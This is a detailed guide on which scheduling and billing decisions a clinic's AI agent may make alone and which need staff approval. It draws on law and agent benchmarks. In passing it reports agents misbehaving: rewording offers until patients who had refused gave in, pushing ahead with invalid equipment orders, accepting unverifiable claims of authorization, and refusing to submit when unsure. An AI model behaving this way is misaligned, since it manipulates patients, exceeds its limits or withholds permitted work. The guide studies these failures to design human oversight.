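Under written Veterans Health Administration rules, schedulers searched the calendar every day for openings and offered them first to patients on the official waiting list, by priority group and then by how long they had waited. Next came patients who wanted an earlier appointment than the one they had, and last came same-day referrals and walk-ins. An agent following an order like this doesn't have to choose between patients. If a clinic has no such order, a member of staff should approve the agent's choice.

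The agent can keep to the clinic's order by offering an open slot to one patient at a time, with perhaps 30 minutes to reply. For a slot the next morning, the clinic may have to accept a shorter deadline. Texting twenty people at once and giving the slot to whoever answers first fills it quickly, but this ignores the clinic's order and favors people who can look at their phones at work.

Act then check suits this job because a patient the agent skips by mistake won't know that a slot was open. Staff can find her by comparing the day's offers with the waiting list, then give her the next opening. If the patient who accepts a slot already has a later visit, the agent is also moving a visit, so the limits on moves apply.

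When a visit needs a referral, the agent can check that the referral exists, hasn't expired and is for the right specialty. The referral may still be for the wrong service within that specialty, or too vague to show which visit type the patient needs. If nobody notices, the patient may take a day off work to see a specialist who can't help her, or her insurer may refuse to pay. So although the agent can book the visit, staff should check the referral well beforehand. If the referral is missing or doesn't match, the agent should wait for approval before booking.

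Since 2020, a team of people at each Veterans Health Administration medical center has reviewed referrals for specialty care and discussed the options with the patient, according to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress. The standard is to schedule visits at the system's own facilities within three business days of the referral. A clinic that wants its agent to wait for such a review needs a similar deadline, or the waiting requests will pile up.

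Strict gates can also drive patients away. At Community Health Network, a health system TechTarget describes, many patients gave up when the online booking page told them to "start over" because a specialty had closed its calendar to them. The health system now uses agents that notice when someone abandons a booking and ask how far they would drive or which day they prefer. Similarly, when a referral is missing, a phone agent can tell the caller and send a request to the referring doctor's office. The agent needs no approval for this because the request doesn't reserve anyone's time.

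### Double-booking

Clinics sometimes book two patients into one slot on purpose because some patients don't come. When both come, one waits, the delay spreads to later patients, and the doctor may finish late. A scheduling program can reduce these delays by predicting which patients are likely to miss a visit and putting them in the shared slots.

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) shows that if one racial group has a higher average risk of missing visits, a scheduling program designed to keep total waiting low will put its members in shared slots more often, including those who always come. To illustrate with made-up numbers, two patients who each have a 10% chance of missing their visit will both turn up 81% of the time, while two who each have a 40% chance will both turn up only 36% of the time. The program will therefore book the second pair into the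 same slot. When either of them comes, she will find the other there 60% of the time, while the more reliable patients have their slots to themselves.

Samorani and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show risk than its other patients. With the best existing scheduling methods, the Black patients waited about 30% longer. The researchers then changed the program's goal from minimizing all patients' combined waiting time to minimizing the waiting time of the group expected to wait longest. The gap disappeared, and the combined cost of patient waiting, doctor idle time and overtime stayed about the same. Methods that didn't use race didn't achieve both results, so a clinic can't solve the problem simply by hiding race from the software.

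INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, presents the 30% gap as one Black patients can face at doctors' offices in general. The figure comes from one clinic's patients, and the gap at another clinic could be larger or smaller. The mechanism is more general, because missed visits often go along with poor transport, lack of insurance or unsteady work. Wherever those differ between groups, a program that double-books the patients most likely to miss visits will make some groups wait longer.

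This is a strong reason not to let an agent double-book alone. It is also a reason not to use act then check, even though staff can undo a double-booking before the day. A reviewer sees one booking at a time, and each looks sensible because, for example, the patient did miss her last two visits, so the disparity shows only in the totals. The clinic should therefore have a person approve each double-booking, keep no-show histories out of the agent's proposals, and compare waiting times between groups of patients every few months. The people who run the clinic should decide, as a matter of policy, whether to use no-show predictions at all.

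The agent needs no approval in one case. In the veterans' system, the scheduler had to overbook if a clinician asked to see a patient on a specific date and that day was full. The clinician, whose day would run late, had already made the decision. An agent can carry out such an order alone, up to a daily maximum the clinic sets in advance.

### Overriding a block-out

An agent that books an open slot carries out a decision the clinic has already made, but one that overrides a block-out reverses such a decision. The agent usually does not know why the time was blocked. The doctor might be doing a procedure, attending a meeting that could be moved, keeping the time free for urgent patients or picking up her child.

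The harm also falls on the doctor and other patients, who aren't on the call. If the time was reserved for urgent visits, the person harmed may be someone who hasn't fallen ill yet. The agent hears only from the caller, who has good reason to press her case and may be right that it is special. If the agent weighs her reasons against a reason it doesn't know, it will tend to grant her too much.

Some scheduling software already treats overrides as a separate permission. Carestream Dental's *Viewing an Existing Appointment*, a manual page for orthodontic practices, recommends giving the right to override the doctor's time only to specific individuals. *Scheduling Override Code Maintenance*, a help page for another product, describes software that requires a reason code from anyone who books against a rule. That software tracks overrides, can mark them on the schedule with an icon, and lets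 the practice restrict the codes to certain operators. A clinic can use such a permission to keep its agent out of blocked time. The person approving an override also needs to know why the rule exists, which the reason code doesn't record.

The best remedy is for whoever closes the time to record why, whom to ask about it, and when it reopens, if it does. The agent can book a block-out marked "urgent visits, opens to everyone at 8 a.m. on the day" alone after 8 a.m., with no override, because the slot is then open. For one marked "procedures, ask Dr. Lee," the agent knows to request Dr. Lee's approval. If nobody recorded anything, the agent should send the request to whoever manages that doctor's schedule.

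Removing a block-out has a wider effect than booking into it once, because any later caller can then take the time. Changing a doctor's hours or the daily limit on double-bookings also affects later bookings. The Veterans Health Administration did not let schedulers make such changes. Providers or their service requested them, a manager approved closures, and a separate specialist entered the new settings. The agent should leave these changes to staff, and the easiest way to ensure this is to give it no access to the settings.

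There is some evidence on whether a language model will respect a closed time when someone asks it to book that time anyway. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, had ChatGPT 5.4 plan treatments at a cancer department with three radiation machines. Radiotherapy is hard to schedule because most patients come every weekday for weeks. New patients could start only at certain times and never on a Friday, some treatments fit only one machine, and patients with two treatments a day needed at least six hours between them.

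The researchers simulated a year with 1,400 new patients. Each day they gave the model the rules, the current calendar and the new arrivals, and it wrote a schedule without using other software. A conventional program then checked the result against the rules, and people checked samples. The final schedules broke none of the rules. Nearly 99% of treatments fell within the same one-hour window all week, which patients prefer.

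In ten further tests, the researchers requested impossible bookings, such as a new patient on a Friday or more new patients than there were starting times. The model identified the conflict in all ten and suggested another date or asked for human review. This is encouraging for block-outs, but ten tests are few, and the instructions had told the model how to handle such requests. The tests also didn't include a caller who kept insisting.

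Zhang and colleagues also replanned six real weeks, with 2,043 appointments, and compared the results with what the clinic had done. They gave the model three sets of goals.

| Schedule | Idle machine time per day | Treatments within the same hour all week | Treatments that switched machine | Days with overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own | 466 min | 86.7% | 5.6% | 20% |
| Model, steady times | 107 min | 99.9% | 52.6% | 0% |
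| Model, steady times and same machine | 230 min | 99.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Model, same goals but shorter gaps | 130 min | 99.5% | 7.7% | 0% |

The model looks much better than the clinic, but the clinic's staff had a harder job because they also had to deal with whatever the model's version left out, which could include urgent patients, machine failures and patients who couldn't make the proposed time. The switching column is more useful here. When the researchers didn't ask the model to keep patients on the same machine, more than half of the treatments switched machines, whereas the clinic's staff had kept switching low.

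The early versions of the instructions led to similar surprises. The model left some patients out despite having room for them, because it treated any workable schedule as acceptable. It left needless gaps and let one machine finish hours before the others. When patients had two treatments in one day, it sometimes scheduled the second late in the day, occasionally after closing time. It also ignored some rules that appeared only once in the instructions, so the researchers repeated the important ones. Several of these schedules broke no written rule, but an experienced scheduler would have rejected them. An agent considering a block-out lacks that unwritten knowledge.

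Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model should propose schedules, a program should check them, and an expert should approve them before anything changes. They say that letting the model write directly to the clinical system is not a near-term goal. Each schedule also took about five minutes, which would be a problem during a phone call.

### Callers who report symptoms

Deciding how soon a sick person needs to be seen is a medical judgment, even when it takes the form of picking a slot. At the Veterans Health Administration, when a patient called or walked in wanting to be seen, a nurse or another licensed clinician assessed her and chose the date, and a human scheduler entered it. An agent should have no more authority than that scheduler. It should pass the caller to a nurse, and once the nurse has chosen a date, it can make the booking.

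Taken literally, this would send most new problems to a nurse, including the sore knee that the agent booked for Thursday at 10:20. But the directive recommended that clinics write standard procedures so that schedulers could apply decisions the clinical team had already made, for instance on walk-in patients or flu shots. A clinic's doctors can likewise decide in advance that a knee that has ached for weeks is a routine visit, and that a hot, swollen knee with a fever is not. The agent asks the questions the doctors wrote. If the answers fit the routine description, it books an open slot. If they don't, or if the caller is vague, it transfers the call.

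Emergencies need a faster route. CareConnect searches the caller's words for warning phrases before passing them to the language model. If it finds one, it skips the model and directs the caller to emergency care, in English or Arabic. It handles requests for a diagnosis or medical advice similarly, with a fixed refusal. The same words always produce the same response, and callers can't change it by arguing. But the filter can miss an emergency when the caller doesn't use the expected words, such as when someone having a heart attack says she feels "off" and asks for an appointment tomorrow.

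The filter and the agent together handled 144 of the 150 safety cases correctly. Hasan and colleagues write that the agent recognized chest pain, breathing trouble, severe bleeding, loss of consciousness and suspected stroke, but they don't explain the six failures, and their list of causes for all 56 failures doesn't include missed emergencies. The six might be harmless, such as clumsily worded refusals, or some might involve patients who needed an ambulance. At that rate, a clinic with, say, 50 symptom calls a week would mishandle two a week. The researchers also produced both the filter and the test cases, so the system could well do worse with callers who choose their own words.

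The agent should therefore transfer the call whenever it is in doubt, even if the caller uses none of the listed warning phrases. At night there may be nobody to transfer to. The clinic then needs an on-call nurse line, and for anything on the emergency list the agent should tell the caller to dial 911 instead of taking a message.

Slots reserved for urgent visits need the same protection. The agent should fill one only after a nurse has assigned the patient to it, and can then make the booking alone. If the agent could open these slots to anyone who reports severe pain, callers who want an early appointment would soon learn to report it, and no slots would be left when a nurse needed one.

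Patients can also feel pressure to understate their symptoms. At Community Health Network's urgent care centers, patients who book online must tick a box to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency. Some overlook it and get stuck, and according to TechTarget the agent shows them where the box is. That helps a patient with a sore throat who missed the box. But a patient with chest pain may have left it empty because she couldn't honestly tick it, and the same prompt could nudge her into a false answer. The agent would do better to ask what is wrong before it points to the box. The health system reports 95% satisfaction among users, but a patient who wrongly ticked the box might also be satisfied until her visit.

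## Billing: which adjustments, waivers and claims need a person

Billing decisions affect insurers as well as patients, because an insurer pays part of most bills. When that insurer is Medicare or Medicaid, the public programs for older, disabled and low-income Americans, federal law restricts which charges the clinic may forgive, which payments it may keep and what it may claim. The usual tiers are below, with illustrative limits.

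| Action | Usual tier | Main reason | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a balance | Act alone | The account doesn't change | No promises; disputes go to a biller |
| Take a payment | Act alone | The patient chooses to pay, and the clinic can refund her | The balance owed |
| Offer a payment plan | Act alone | Every patient gets the same terms | Four payments, no interest or fees |
| Write off a small balance | Act then check | Errors are cheap but easy to miss | $15, after two unpaid statements |
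| Waive a copayment or a large balance | Staff only | The decision rests on one patient's finances | Collects the request and the documents |
| Refund a patient | Act then check | Staff can stop a wrong refund the same day | $50, to the card that paid |
| Return an insurer's overpayment | Approve first | One overpayment may point to others | Flags it the same day |
| Send an account to collections | Approve first | The patient may not be able to undo the harm | Prepares the file |
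| Submit a claim as coded | Act then check | Staff can correct a claim soon after it goes out | No changes to codes |
| Correct a claim | Approve first | The change may alter what the clinic says it did | Fixes typing errors in names and ID numbers |
| Appeal a denied claim | Approve first | The argument often depends on medical facts | Drafts the appeal |
| Abandon a denied claim | Approve first | The clinic loses the money for good | Gives the reason and the deadline |

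The federal laws behind these tiers mostly govern how the clinic must make a decision or by what date. They rarely require a person to make it. When the table assigns a decision to a person, it is usually as a precaution.

### Payments and payment plans

An agent can explain a balance without a person if it reads the account correctly. Insurers send the clinic a payment notice that marks each unpaid amount with a code. "CO," for contractual obligation, means the clinic has to absorb the amount, and "PR," for patient responsibility, means it may bill the patient. If the agent confuses the two codes, it could ask the knee patient for the $90 contractual adjustment as well as her $15. A caller who says she never had the test on her bill needs a biller, because the clinic may have charged her insurer for it too.

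The agent can also safely take payments. The patient should enter her card number on the phone's keypad or a secure web page, so that neither the language model nor the call recording captures it. The card industry's security standard forbids merchants from keeping a card's security code once a payment has gone through, and an ordinary call recording would keep a code read aloud.

The agent also needs a limit on how hard it may press patients for money. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated healthcare administration, including calls that invited patients into care programs. In 337 of the 5,886 failed runs, the agent kept rewording the offer until a patient who had refused said yes. An agent whose instructions reward it for collecting balances could do the same to someone who can't afford to pay. It should ask for payment once, offer a payment plan once,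 and then accept the answer.

A clinic that offers payment plans may be subject to federal lending rules. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, applies to businesses that regularly give consumers credit that either carries a finance charge or is payable under a written agreement in more than four installments, not counting a down payment. "Regularly" generally means more than 25 times in a calendar year. A clinic that meets this test must give the patient written disclosures, including the payment schedule, before the patient is bound by the agreement.

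A plan that splits a $400 balance into four monthly payments of $100 would not meet this definition, as long as the clinic adds no interest or fee. A plan with six monthly payments would meet it once the clinic had signed enough of them. The regulation does not prohibit software from offering the longer plan or producing the disclosures. A cautious clinic would let the agent offer up to four payments and send requests for more to a biller, at least until a lawyer has approved the paperwork.

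### Waivers and small write-offs

Section 1128A of the Social Security Act lets the government fine a clinic that offers a Medicare or Medicaid patient something of value that is likely to influence her choice of provider. Waiving coinsurance or a deductible counts as offering something of value. The section exempts a waiver if the clinic doesn't advertise it, doesn't routinely grant waivers, and has either determined in good faith that the patient is in financial need or failed to collect after reasonable efforts.

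A second law, the Anti-Kickback Statute, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay for business that a federal health program covers. In a 1994 fraud alert, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services warned that routine waivers could break this law and explained how they can also make a claim false. Suppose a supplier charges $100 and always waives the patient's 20%. Its real charge is $80, so Medicare should pay 80% of that, or $64, but it pays $80 if the supplier bills for $100.

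Private insurers rely largely on their contracts. In *Kennedy v. Connecticut General Life Insurance* (1991), a chiropractor had agreed to accept whatever the insurer paid and not charge the patient the rest. A federal appeals court held that the insurer owed nothing, because its policy covered only charges the patient was legally obliged to pay. Waiving a deductible can also make an insurer start paying for a patient's care too soon. If a clinic reports a $400 charge and then forgives it, the insurer may still count $400 toward the patient's deductible.

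None of these rules requires a human to assess the patient's finances. Section 1128A places the duty on the "person" granting the waiver, a term that includes organizations. A program that compared pay stubs with a written income scale could arguably make the assessment, but a clinic that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. Legislators can explicitly require a human decision. California's SB 1120 (2024), for example, requires a licensed clinician to make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

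There are still good reasons to have a person decide. A clinic whose agent grants nearly every request on the caller's word will struggle to show that it judged each case in good faith, or that its waivers weren't routine. The agent may also believe claims it can't check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of an AI model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. The finding comes from an automated test of the model's general behavior, but a caller who says "Dr. Lee already agreed to cancel this" makes the same kind of claim.

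The $400 waiver should therefore start in the staff-only tier. The agent can take the request, send the hardship form, and check that the patient has returned it with proof of income. The approve-first tier would be cheaper if reviewers caught most of the agent's errors, but a clinic new to the agent doesn't yet know whether they will. If the clinic has a written income scale and later finds that its reviewers read the documents, it can move the requests the scale covers to the approve-first tier.

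The same applies to a $30 copayment. The sum is small, but a clinic that lets its agent waive copayments on request could soon be waiving them routinely.

The $15 balance is harder to classify because it can be a write-off or a waiver, depending on what the clinic has done to collect it. If the patient has ignored two statements, the clinic can reasonably argue that it tried to collect and failed. If the agent clears the $15 the first time she complains, the clinic has forgiven her coinsurance without determining need or trying to collect. Section 1128A sets no minimum dollar amount and no number of letters that would count as reasonable efforts.

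A clinic shouldn't rely on the federal allowance for small patient gifts to forgive a $15 debt, because the allowance excludes cash and its equivalents. It applies to gifts from providers to Medicare and Medicaid patients, and in 2016 the inspector general raised its limits to $15 per gift and $75 a year.

The agent should write off small balances only when the account meets the clinic's conditions, whether or not the patient has called. A nightly program could do this just as well. The agent also shouldn't tell callers about the $15 limit for write-offs, because that comes close to advertising a waiver.

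### Placing the agent on a ladder of dollar limits

Federal law sets dollar limits on some U.S. government decisions to forgive debts. Under 31 U.S.C. 3711, an agency can generally settle a debt of up to $100,000, excluding interest, but needs the Department of Justice's approval to settle a larger one. Under 26 U.S.C. 7122, the tax authorities need a lawyer's opinion on file before they settle a civil tax debt of $50,000 or more.

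These limits are far too high for a clinic, but both have a feature worth copying: they depend on the size of the whole debt rather than the part forgiven. Under a clinic rule of this kind, an agent with a $15 limit couldn't take $15 off a $400 balance. It would have no authority over that balance at all. An illustrative ladder for a clinic might look like this:

| Who decides | Write-off after failed collection | Waiver for financial need |
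|---|---|---|
| Agent | Balances up to $15, checked the same day | None |
| Biller | Up to $50 | None |
| Billing supervisor | Up to $500 | Up to $500 |
| Practice manager | Up to $2,500 | Up to $2,500 |
| Owners or board | Anything larger | Anything larger |

The agent should have less authority than the newest biller, partly because it handles more balances. If a biller handles 100 balances of $15 a month and wrongly writes off 5% of them, the clinic loses $75. If an agent handles 2,000 with the same error rate, the clinic loses $1,500. The cap on write-offs per patient wouldn't prevent this, so the agent also needs a cap on its monthly total.

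An agent that takes payments and also writes off balances breaks the accounting rule that separates those jobs. The rule exists mainly to prevent theft, but it also exposes honest mistakes. Suppose a patient pays $15 and the agent credits it to someone else's account. Her account still shows $15 owing, so after two more statements the agent writes it off. She stops getting bills, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing payment. The staff member who checks the write-offs should also look for payments that the agent credited to the wrong account.

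### When the agent promises to forgive a bill

The best-known case on a chatbot's promises is Canada's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Under the policy on another page of the website, passengers could not apply after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

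British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission." The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

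The decision doesn't bind American courts, or even other courts in Canada, but American law does recognize contracts made through software. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract that an automated program helped form can stand if the program's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, covers contracts between a person and an automated program, even if no employee reviewed what the program did.

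A patient may have trouble enforcing a promise to forgive her bill. American courts generally don't enforce a promise if the other side gave nothing for it, and a patient who is told she needn't pay $400 has usually given nothing. She has a better case if relying on the promise harmed her, for example because she let the deadline for financial assistance pass. Her case is also stronger if the promise settled a real dispute over the bill, because both sides then gave something up.

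For a Medicare or Medicaid patient, the promise itself can cause legal trouble, because section 1128A covers offers as well as completed waivers. So the clinic can't honor every mistaken promise just to keep patients happy. A manager has to decide whether the patient qualifies for a waiver and write to her promptly if she doesn't.

It is easier to prevent an agent from promising to forgive a balance than to deal with the promise afterward. When a caller asks for forgiveness, the agent can give a fixed reply: only the billing office can reduce a balance, it will review the caller's finances, and the caller still owes the amount until it decides. Saying this during the conversation protects the clinic better than a notice on its website. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds even though the airline's website stated the correct policy.

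### Refunds and overpayments

Refunds to patients and repayments to insurers need different tiers. If a patient pays $400 at the desk and her insurer later covers $50 of it, the agent can refund the $50 once the insurer's payment is final, but should refund it only to the card she used. Otherwise, someone with a patient's name and date of birth could ask for the refund on a new card. A clinic can usually cancel a card refund until the day's transactions settle, so staff should check refunds before then.

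Section 1128J of the Social Security Act requires a provider to report and return a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, or by the due date of any corresponding cost report if that is later. A clinic that knowingly keeps the money past the deadline can be liable under the False Claims Act.

The deadline for returning an overpayment depends on when the clinic has "identified" it. Since January 2025, Medicare's regulations have treated an overpayment as identified when the clinic knowingly receives or keeps the money. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The regulations pause the deadline for up to 180 days while the clinic investigates in good faith whether there are related overpayments.

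An agent can make this deadline easier or harder to meet. Suppose it finds that Medicare paid $120 twice for the same visit, and logs the error where nobody reads it. Six months later, the clinic would have a weak case that it hadn't known. An agent that looks for overpayments should send each one to a named person the same day, with the date it found the error. That protects the clinic whether a court would count the 60 days from the agent's note or from when the biller read it.

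A person should review the repayment, even though the law doesn't require human approval. A duplicate payment might be a single mistake, but it might also come from a billing setting that has affected 200 other claims. Medicare's rules cover overpayments from the past six years, so returning $120 and closing the file could leave most of the overpayments unreturned.

### Sending an account to collections

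A person should approve sending a patient's account to a collection agency, because taking the account back later doesn't undo the effects on the patient. The agency may call her for months, and she may avoid the clinic when she next needs care.

An agent can check several legal conditions on collection. Nonprofit hospitals with federal tax exemption, and many of their clinics, must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance before they sue her or report her to a credit bureau. They generally must also wait at least 120 days after the first bill before doing either. The No Surprises Act lets uninsured and self-paying patients dispute a bill that exceeds the clinic's written estimate by $400 or more. While the dispute is open, the clinic may not send the bill to collections or threaten to. State laws often add conditions.

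Before an account is referred to collections, an agent can confirm that 120 days have passed and that no dispute or hardship application is open. The biller should look for problems the account doesn't show clearly, such as returned letters that suggest the patient has moved and never saw a bill. The biller should also check whether the patient has recently died, because an automatic referral would result in a collector pursuing her family.

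### Submitting and correcting claims

In a claim, the clinic tells the insurer what care it provided and why. The False Claims Act makes a clinic liable if it knowingly submits a false claim to a federal program. "Knowingly" has the same broad meaning here as in the overpayment rules. The clinic can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of at least $13,946 per claim, under the 2024 inflation adjustment. Medicare would normally pay $120 of the $150 allowed for the follow-up visit. If the clinic knowingly billed for a visit that never took place, it could owe $360 plus the penalty.

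An honest mistake doesn't create liability under the False Claims Act, whether a biller or an agent made it. But the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually knew and believed. If the billing manager suspects that the agent is choosing the wrong codes and lets it continue, the errors no longer look like honest mistakes.

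Software already sends many claims to insurers without a person checking each one, and the law permits this. The clinic remains responsible for a claim whoever sends it. The form that providers sign to bill Medicare electronically makes them responsible for claims from their employees and anyone else acting for them.

The agent may submit a claim when a clinician or coder has chosen the codes and the billing software finds no errors. Staff should check a batch of claims soon after submission, so they can replace or cancel any with mistakes before the insurer pays. Approving every claim beforehand would add a second human check to claims that a person has already coded.

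Unlike fixing a misspelled name, changing a diagnosis, a procedure code or the length of a visit changes what the clinic says it did, so it calls for more care. Suppose an insurer denies a knee scan because the diagnosis on the claim doesn't justify it. An agent trying to get the claim paid could find a diagnosis that would, perhaps in an old note, but only the clinician knows whether it was the reason for the scan. A coder or the clinician therefore has to approve any change to a code before the agent resubmits the claim.

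### Appealing and abandoning denied claims

When an insurer denies a claim, the clinic can correct it, appeal, or give up the money. For a Medicare claim, the clinic has 120 days from receiving the decision to file the first appeal. If nobody acts, the clinic loses the money by default. An agent that sets difficult denials aside can therefore cost the clinic as much as one that wrongly writes them off.

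The agent can sort denials by deadline and amount, find the records, and draft the appeal. A biller approves the draft, with a clinician's help if the dispute is about medical need. Deciding not to appeal also needs a biller's approval, even when that is clearly right, because the biller has to check what happens to the balance. The clinic can't simply move an amount marked "CO" (contractual obligation) to the patient's bill.

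*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this work in imitation versions of a health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The researchers built these after watching staff do such jobs for more than 100 hours. The agents clicked and typed as a person would. They had 135 tasks: 60 on prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment, 60 on denials and appeals, and 15 on orders for medical equipment.

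In a simple denial task, the agent read the file and chose a next step, such as writing off the claim, resubmitting it or appealing. In a harder one, it had to find a high-value denial, file an appeal with supporting documents, and record its work. The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, each graded pass or fail, and counted a task as a success only if the agent passed every subtask in it.

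The two best agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with its developer's own software for operating a computer.

| Tasks completed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Appeals and denials | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Equipment orders | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| All | 36.3% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of subtasks, the highest share of any agent, but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Small error rates add up over a long task, and the average task had 12.6 subtasks. If an agent gets each subtask right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes about 52% of tasks (0.95^12.6). To complete 95% of tasks, it would need to get about 99.6% of subtasks right.

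Errors aren't really independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. At 82.8% per subtask, it predicts that GPT-5.4 would complete about 9% of tasks, but the model completed 26.7%. Its errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, leaving more of the easy ones error-free, and tasks also differ in length. The formula still shows why an agent that seems competent at each step can fail most long jobs. Writing off a $15 balance might take three steps, and at 99% per step the agent would get about 97% of such write-offs right, compared with 88% for a task of average length.

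The agents' strengths and weaknesses support having them prepare denials for a biller. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found the right information about 96% of the time. But they got the final action right, such as submitting a form or choosing how to handle a denial, only 70.7% and 66.2% of the time, respectively. The biller still has to check the file, because Bedi and colleagues found that agents forgot details from earlier steps, avoided downloading and attaching documents, and rarely went back when they discovered something was missing.

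Agents also carried on when they should have stopped. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must process an order for a feeding pump. The patient's file contains the required evaluation, but it is more than six months old, which makes the order invalid, so the agent should stop and record why. Many agents could read the date but continued anyway, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork. Handler doesn't say how often this happened. In billing, ordinary software can compare the dates and block the submission, so the clinic needn't depend on the agent to notice.

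### What newer models change

Developers have since replaced the models in the study. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Part of the rise from 36.3% may be due to the test conditions. Anthropic ran its own version of the benchmark once per model, gave the agents guides to each website, and had Opus 4.8 grade the answers that needed judgment, including its own. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic warns against comparing these results directly with the published ones.

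The older model's results depended heavily on the setup. In the researchers' standard software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks when it worked from screenshots and 51.9%, the same score as the newer models, when it got a structured list of the buttons and fields instead. With step-by-step instructions for each task, agents in that software exceeded 90%. Such instructions remove much of the judgment the test is meant to measure, and real insurers' websites rarely provide such clean lists. Still, a clinic may gain more from connecting the agent directly to its billing system and writing out the steps of common jobs than from buying a newer model.

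Bedi and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks. It then completed 14 of the remaining 35 (40%), up 23 percentage points. That is a large gain, but the test was small and used the same imitation systems as the training.

Anthropic's more recent system cards, for Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, include no results on this benchmark. Their only healthcare tests cover medical conversations and professional clinical tasks. The nearest substitute in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is AutomationBench, in which an agent runs a simulated company's business processes and must follow its written policies. Opus 5 completed 26.0% of those tasks, up from 17.0% for Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of legal work, Opus 5 met about 94% of the criteria but met all of them in only 24% of tasks. Neither test involves medical bills, but newer models evidently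 still fail many long jobs because of a few errors.

### Longer cases and repeated runs

χ-Bench, from May 2026, gives agents direct software connections instead of a screen, so clicking errors don't count against them. It has 75 tasks across prior authorization, insurers' reviews of such requests, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their care. None of them concerns a patient's balance. Chen and colleagues supplied a handbook of 1,290 documents and ran 30 combinations of models and agent software three times per task.

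The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks on an average run. It succeeded on all three runs for 18.7% of tasks, and no other combination did better. An agent that handles a case correctly once may well fail it the next time, so a clinic shouldn't trust it after a single successful demonstration. backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a newer record for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, without giving the score. Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested people on all the tasks, so it is unclear how far the agents trail trained staff.

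The most common failures, about 35%, were errors of medical judgment or protocol. In another 23%, the agent never took a required final step, and in 16% it got stuck, gave up or ran out of time. For a denied claim, either of the last two kinds of failure could mean a missed deadline. A clinic that reviews only what the agent has done would miss them, so staff also need a list of the cases the agent hasn't finished.

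Removing the handbook's instructions on insurers' reviews lowered a GPT-5.5 agent's score on those tasks from 32.0% to 17.3%. But more written guidance didn't always help. On prior authorization, the agent did slightly better with neither the instructions nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only one, it kept checking and then refused to submit when unsure, whereas with neither it went ahead and the result often passed.

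Chen and colleagues also tested an agent acting for the clinic with one acting for the insurer, both using GPT-5.5. The clinic's agent had completed 30.4% of the 23 tasks when working alone, but the pair completed none when both sides had to do their part correctly. In most cases the insurer's side never reached a doctor's decision. A clinic whose agent deals with an insurer's agent should expect some requests to stall without either side reporting a fault, and should have a biller call the insurer when a reply is late.

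Giving an agent many cases at once made the results much worse. When the researchers gave two agents all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, the agents completed an average of 3.8%. In the sessions they inspected, a typical agent had 21 cases open at once, saved partial work on many, and finished few. A clinic should therefore start a new session for each denied claim and keep the list of deadlines in ordinary software, outside the agent's memory.

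## Writing the rules as decision tables and enforcing them in software

Once a clinic has chosen its tiers, it has to write them down in a form that managers can sign and software can run. A prose policy is easy for front-desk staff to read, but it can leave cases undefined. For example, "The agent may book an open slot if the visit type is right and the referral is in order" doesn't specify what happens when the visit type is wrong.

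### Prose, flowcharts and tables

Such gaps are hard to see in prose. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched for them in two policies from τ²-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an imitation airline, store or phone company. Reading the airline's and the store's policies clause by clause, Cao found 17 places where a competent agent could justify more than one action. They fall into five types, shown here with invented examples from a clinic:

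| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the case | It explains how to move one visit, but not how to swap two patients' visits |
| It covers the topic but misses the edge | The agent may write off balances "under $15," and the balance is exactly $15 |
| Two clear rules contradict each other | "Never book into held slots" and "See every patient within a week of leaving the hospital" |
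| A rule relies on an undefined term | Only "established patients" may book by phone, and nobody has said how long a patient stays established |
| The policy doesn't say whether steps may be combined | The agent may not move a visit by three weeks, but it may cancel the visit and book a new one |

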